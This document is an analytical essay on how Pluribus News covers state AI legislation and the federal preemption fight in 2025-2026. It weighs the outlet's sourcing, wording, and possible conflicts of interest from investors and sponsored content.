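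On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order on state AI rules. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the rules in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce, but it did not ban them, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws*. The commerce secretary was to identify objectionable laws and set conditions on remaining BEAD money, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state rules on child safety and on governments' own use of AI.

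Pluribus News' *States push back on Trump AI executive order* opened by reporting that officials of both parties were condemning the order and, in some cases, disregarding it. Maroney, who was preparing a bill on transparency and chatbots, said the order "doesn't change my plans". The free part of the article ends there, before citing any Republican. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) supports the claim about both parties, reporting that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had called for an alternative that would protect children as well as American competitiveness.

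But some states held back. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* found that the threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to do less on AI that session, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for listing the laws it objected to.

### A private group chat

Some lawmakers also cooperated privately. In March 2026, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* described a chat on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, where nine legislators from seven states, all Democrats, traded bill language and lobbying intelligence. Bores had founded the chat the year before, and Priestley was a member. Both also belonged to Future Caucus's task force, which was evenly split between the parties.

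Bores gave an example of the chat's influence. While negotiating New York's frontier-model law, he and his co-sponsor set aside a section on third-party audits that they thought had become too weak. Others in the chat had feared that lobbyists would treat it as the upper limit for audit bills elsewhere. Pluribus News was founded to cover this kind of borrowing between states, but it does not appear to have reported on the chat, though it could have done so in a subscriber-only story. Its free stories on the working group and the task force emphasize cooperation between the parties, while the Axios report shows that some of the same Democrats also planned strategy on their own.

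### Preemption in 2026

Little of Pluribus News' own reporting on preemption in 2026 is public, so nonsubscribers have to look elsewhere for the federal side of the fight. Its open or partly open stories that year on chatbots, child safety and the Illinois frontier-model law are not mainly about preemption. The R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* reproduces part of a Pluribus News story about the chatbot bills it expected that year. In that excerpt, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute who supports preemption, predicted a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state policies.

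The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March, seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard. State lawmakers objected, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) noted that the plan conflicted with laws in Republican as well as Democratic states.

The Justice Department's task force had its first success in April, in the Colorado lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the state agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department joined the suit, and that a court order blocking enforcement followed. This contradicts *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), a June Associated Press story that reported no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state AI law. Colorado replaced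 the law before any court decided whether it was valid, so the constitutional argument remains untested there.

In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, asking for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

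As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI regulation in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) identified the leading bill as the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, whose three-year proposal had alarmed state leaders in June. The bill would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate deployers and apply their general laws.

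Trahan now wants to go further in the states' favor. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and any state law that protected people more would survive. Illinois could then keep its audit requirement if it was stricter than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves her chances there. But under her proposal, someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

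## Does the coverage lean to one side?

Slant is a consistent lean in which stories an outlet chooses, whom it quotes and how it words things. Pluribus News could lean toward a party, toward regulating AI, or toward state power over federal power, each independently of the others. The moratorium split Republicans, for example, so a story that quotes mostly Republicans can still favor state regulation. The stories open to nonsubscribers show no clear preference for either party. In them, the outlet gives supporters of state AI rules more room than opponents and largely takes it for granted that states should be making policy.

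### The claim to be nonpartisan

In its anniversary note, Pluribus News described its mission as "in-depth, nonpartisan, independent reporting". In 2022, Wilson had given Peck a commercial reason for being nonpartisan. He said that if he argued for a liberal or conservative position, "I'm shutting off half my audience", because his readers were people "with Rs and Ds after their names".

That incentive mainly discourages favoring a party. Legislators of both parties want to keep their power to legislate, so a story that sided with the states against Congress would not drive away half of Wilson's readers. A lean toward regulation would not necessarily offend one party more than the other either, since AI bills have sponsors in both. But it might annoy lobbyists and corporate staff, many of whom work for companies that want fewer rules. They far outnumber legislators in the market Wilson described.

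No media-bias service appears to have rated Pluribus News. The best-known ratings of similar outlets come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers score publications for bias and accuracy. It rates StateScoop, which covers technology in state and local government, "least biased". It places News from the States, a rival statehouse network, on the left because of "editorial positions that routinely favor the left". It rates both outlets high for factual reporting.

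Neither rating covers Pluribus News, and a reviewer would have less opinion writing to judge there. State Affairs says its newsrooms make no endorsements and have no opinion section. The *About Us* page of Pluribus News invites readers to submit op-eds, but it still lists the old staff and owner, so the invitation may also be out of date.

### Who gets quoted

The table gives a rough count of the named people quoted in each of three free stories from 2025: the March story on resistance to AI bills, the June story on the moratorium and the September story on super PACs.

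| Story | Defending state AI rules | On the other side | Last person quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, resistance to AI bills | 5: two Democrats, one Republican, two advocates | 3: one Republican, one Democratic governor's commissioner, one industry representative | Democratic sponsor of an AI bill |
| June, moratorium | 7: six Republicans, one Democrat | 1: industry representative | Industry representative |
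| September, super PACs | 4: one Democrat, one Republican, two advocates | 3: super PAC strategists | Advocate for AI rules |

The March figures leave out Governor Polis, who signed Colorado's law but wanted it changed. The totals are 16 to 7, though Fiefia and Maroney each appear in two stories. Three stories from seven months of one year are far too few to establish a consistent lean, especially because most of the outlet's later AI reporting is behind a paywall.

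The June story has the widest gap but also the best justification for it. Pluribus News was covering a press conference held by opponents of the moratorium, and five of the seven officials quoted against the moratorium spoke there. The news was that Republicans were breaking with their party in Congress, so an accurate report was bound to lean toward the opponents.

But the story also went beyond the event, adding Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican who had posted against the moratorium on X that day, and a statement from Maroney, both on the same side as the speakers. The only person quoted in favor of the moratorium was Amy Bos of NetChoice, in the last paragraph, after a single sentence saying that the technology industry, venture capitalists and free-market think tanks broadly supported it. The story did not name any member of Congress who backed the moratorium, although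 Ted Cruz had championed it. A quotation from Cruz would have explained why the party's leaders wanted the clause, without weakening the account of the Republicans' revolt.

The March story is more balanced. Pluribus News opened with Vice President Vance and then quoted NetChoice's president, leaving the main supporters of regulation to the second half. However, the headcount slightly understates the supporters' advantage, because the critics' words came from a speech, a letter and a public hearing, while New Mexico Representative Christine Chandler, who was sponsoring a bill on algorithmic discrimination, spoke to Pluribus News directly. The story ended with her calling the warning about stifled innovation "a red herring".

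On super PACs, the numbers on each side are almost even, but the arrangement favors the people the PACs were preparing to fight. The copy that Future Caucus reposted quotes Priestley and Fiefia first and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, who compares the contest to David and Goliath, last. The story quotes Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, twice. It also mentions his group's poll showing bipartisan support for regulation, but doesn't give the questions. Poll results on AI policy can depend heavily on wording, so the story should have included the questions or at least a caution.

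None of this points to a party lean. Republicans make eight of the 12 appearances by elected officials defending state rules, and even without the June story the split is three Democrats to two Republicans. A conservative reader could still object that most of these Republicans disagreed with the Trump administration on AI, and that Republicans who agreed with it hardly appear.

The three stories quote no legislator who opposed an AI bill, which is better evidence of a lean toward regulation. All nine state legislators they quote defend state action on AI, although opposition among legislators was common enough that Connecticut's House never voted on Maroney's 2025 bill. The arguments against regulation come from Washington, governors' administrations and industry, so readers could easily conclude that only people outside the legislatures object to it.

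Pluribus News does seek out critics in other stories. For a story on the 2026 legislative sessions, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, emailed the outlet his objections to chatbot laws. In the excerpt R Street reproduced, he argued that the laws would limit competition, innovation and speech, and that First Amendment challenges to the stricter ones would "take years to sort out". The excerpt also identifies him as a supporter of preemption, which helps readers judge his prediction.

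The newsletter can be one-sided in industry's favor. On 26 March 2026, Pluribus News reported on a New York bill to stop AI platforms from impersonating licensed professionals. The item gave the Consumer Technology Association's view that the bill would interfere with chatbots providing basic information and expose companies to frivolous lawsuits, but it included no reply from the bill's sponsors. Items this short often have room for only one argument, so judging whether the coverage leans to one side would require looking at many of them.

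### How the stories word things

The March 2025 story called the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) the multistate working group's "neutral facilitator", without quotation marks or attribution. That was FPF's own description. Its web page for the group, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, says that FPF "served as a neutral facilitator" while lawmakers set the agenda.

By then the phrase was in dispute. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* describes a social media exchange that January, in which Thierer asked FPF's chief executive about its role in promoting legislation and was told it was a "neutral facilitator". The same account notes that the software company Workday had endorsed the working group's efforts, and that consumer groups thought the resulting bills had loopholes. FPF's neutrality was therefore open to question from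 more than one side. Pluribus News should have attributed the phrase to FPF, or kept to "think tank", the term it had used the previous October.

The story put "a patchwork of state laws" in quotation marks and attributed the phrase to venture capitalists and free-market advocates. That is ordinary, careful attribution. The problem is that the story used quotation marks for opponents' language but not for FPF's.

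"Guardrails" is a more frequent example. The word suggests that rules prevent accidents, whereas critics talk about barriers and burdens. In the October 2024 article excerpted by the Transparency Coalition, Jenkins wrote in his own voice that states were laying down AI's "first guardrails", and that momentum was growing to protect against harm "without hindering innovation". Whether state laws hinder innovation is one of the main points in dispute. In the same article, the coalition's co-founder called its proposals "reasonable guardrails". On 14 May 2026, Pluribus News described the year's chatbot bills as "a bipartisan effort to set up guardrails". The word favors the bills' supporters, but so many politicians and journalists use it that it is weak evidence of intent.

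Some of the wording is more pointed. Pluribus News reported on 23 April 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing lawmakers in Louisiana, Missouri and Tennessee to "squelch" AI bills, when "drop" would have done. The item put the president's phrase "onerous and excessive" in quotation marks but not Florida's "AI bill of rights", which is also a political label. The September 2025 story described companies as trying to "thwart" lawmakers with an "avalanche" of money. But it also said they wanted to elect "pro-AI candidates", a label the industry would welcome because it implies that people who favor regulation oppose AI.

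Pluribus News also describes interest groups unevenly. In the June 2025 story, it introduced Americans for Responsible Innovation, the host of the press conference, by the problems the group works on, including AI's harms and national security. It introduced NetChoice as an industry group that had sued states over technology laws. Both descriptions are accurate and relevant, but only NetChoice's gives readers a reason they might discount the group's claims. In the September story, Pluribus News named the main donors behind Leading the Future, but it described only the money in Encode AI's new PAC and did not say who funds Encode itself.

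The conservative Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that Encode's founder had said in 2023 that its money came mainly from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay. It found that Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026. Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign that January, days before he introduced an AI safety bill that it supported.

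The Examiner has its own slant. Its headline presents the donors' politics as the main fact about the bills, and the timing of a donation does not prove that the donor got anything in return. But the money is relevant in the same way that Meta's is. The two free paragraphs of Pluribus News's February 2026 story on frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah do not mention either nonprofit, though subscribers may have read more. The outlet has reported that advocates help write bills. Its March 2025 story said the Transparency Coalition was working with legislators on 15 bills in 10 states, but the free stories do not mention the advocates' funding.

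### States and Congress

Pluribus News has a stake in state legislatures being important. It was founded on the idea that they lead the country, and on its *About Us* page it offers lawmakers a place to find "their next great idea". In its anniversary note, it predicted that a divided federal government would empower the states and set off a race to make new policy in early 2025, adding, "And we're here for it."

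Pluribus News also has a financial interest in state AI legislation. If Congress preempted most state AI laws, lobbyists and companies would have fewer state bills to follow and less reason to pay someone to track them. An outlet in this position might well treat state action as natural and federal intervention as interference, even if no one there decided to.

A publication about statehouses has to quote the people who work in them, just as a congressional newspaper quotes members of Congress. The commercial interest is also weaker than it first looks. A law that loosens AI rules needs tracking as much as one that tightens them, the preemption fight is good business for a political news outlet, and State Affairs sells federal tracking as an add-on.

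The reply explains why the stories quote so many state lawmakers, but not why all nine quoted in 2025 wanted states to act. The stories sometimes complicate the states' case. Chandler, for instance, told the outlet that a federal solution would be best but that states could not wait for one. Still, the free coverage leans toward the states on this question, mostly in its assumptions. It seldom discusses what a single national rule might do better, such as sparing a small company the cost of complying with several different laws.

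### Investors and advertisers

State Affairs has a conflict of interest because investors with influence over it could gain from its coverage, whether or not they ever interfere. State Affairs (2026) named Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures among its investors. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Founders Fund has backed Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. The OpenAI stake matters more because OpenAI lobbies on the state bills that Pluribus News covers. Proving influence would require further evidence, such as a story dropped after an investor complained.

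The three stories show no sign of influence and, if anything, lean away from what an investor in AI companies would presumably want. The September story, which carried a State Affairs byline, named OpenAI's president as a funder of the campaign against state rules and quoted four people who defend such rules. It did not mention any link between OpenAI and State Affairs' investors, though Khosla Ventures may not have invested by then. This is only limited reassurance, because published stories don't show what an editor decided not to assign. Now that the investors are publicly known, a line of disclosure in stories about OpenAI would be an easy precaution.

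A draft page from State Affairs says its editorial operation is "fully independent from our business and technology teams", but it does not mention investors and still has placeholder text where reporters' job titles should be. The page also refers readers to the company's "standards", but State Affairs does not appear to have published a full ethics code. The *Ethics Policy* of its rival, States Newsroom, binds reporters, editors and freelancers to named professional guidelines and requires two editors to approve any exception. Such a code gives readers published rules against which to judge editors, but it does not guarantee balance, and Media Bias/Fact Check places States Newsroom on the left.

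Advertising poses a more immediate risk than investment, because sponsors pay specifically to influence legislators. State Affairs' *From intelligence to action, everything your team needs to shape outcomes* says that people outside the newsroom produce the branded content sponsors pay for. These writers belong to an "Advocacy Desk", and State Affairs' *state policy impact suite* says the desk turns complex issues into "narratives that resonate with lawmakers and regulators". The same pitch offers advertisers a "trusted editorial environment" and audio messages "hosted by trusted State Affairs voices", but does not say whether those voices are journalists.

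In a sample newsletter on the first of these pages, the top story reports that a privacy bill has cleared a committee. Directly below it, under the label "Sponsored", a business coalition makes its case about the same bill.
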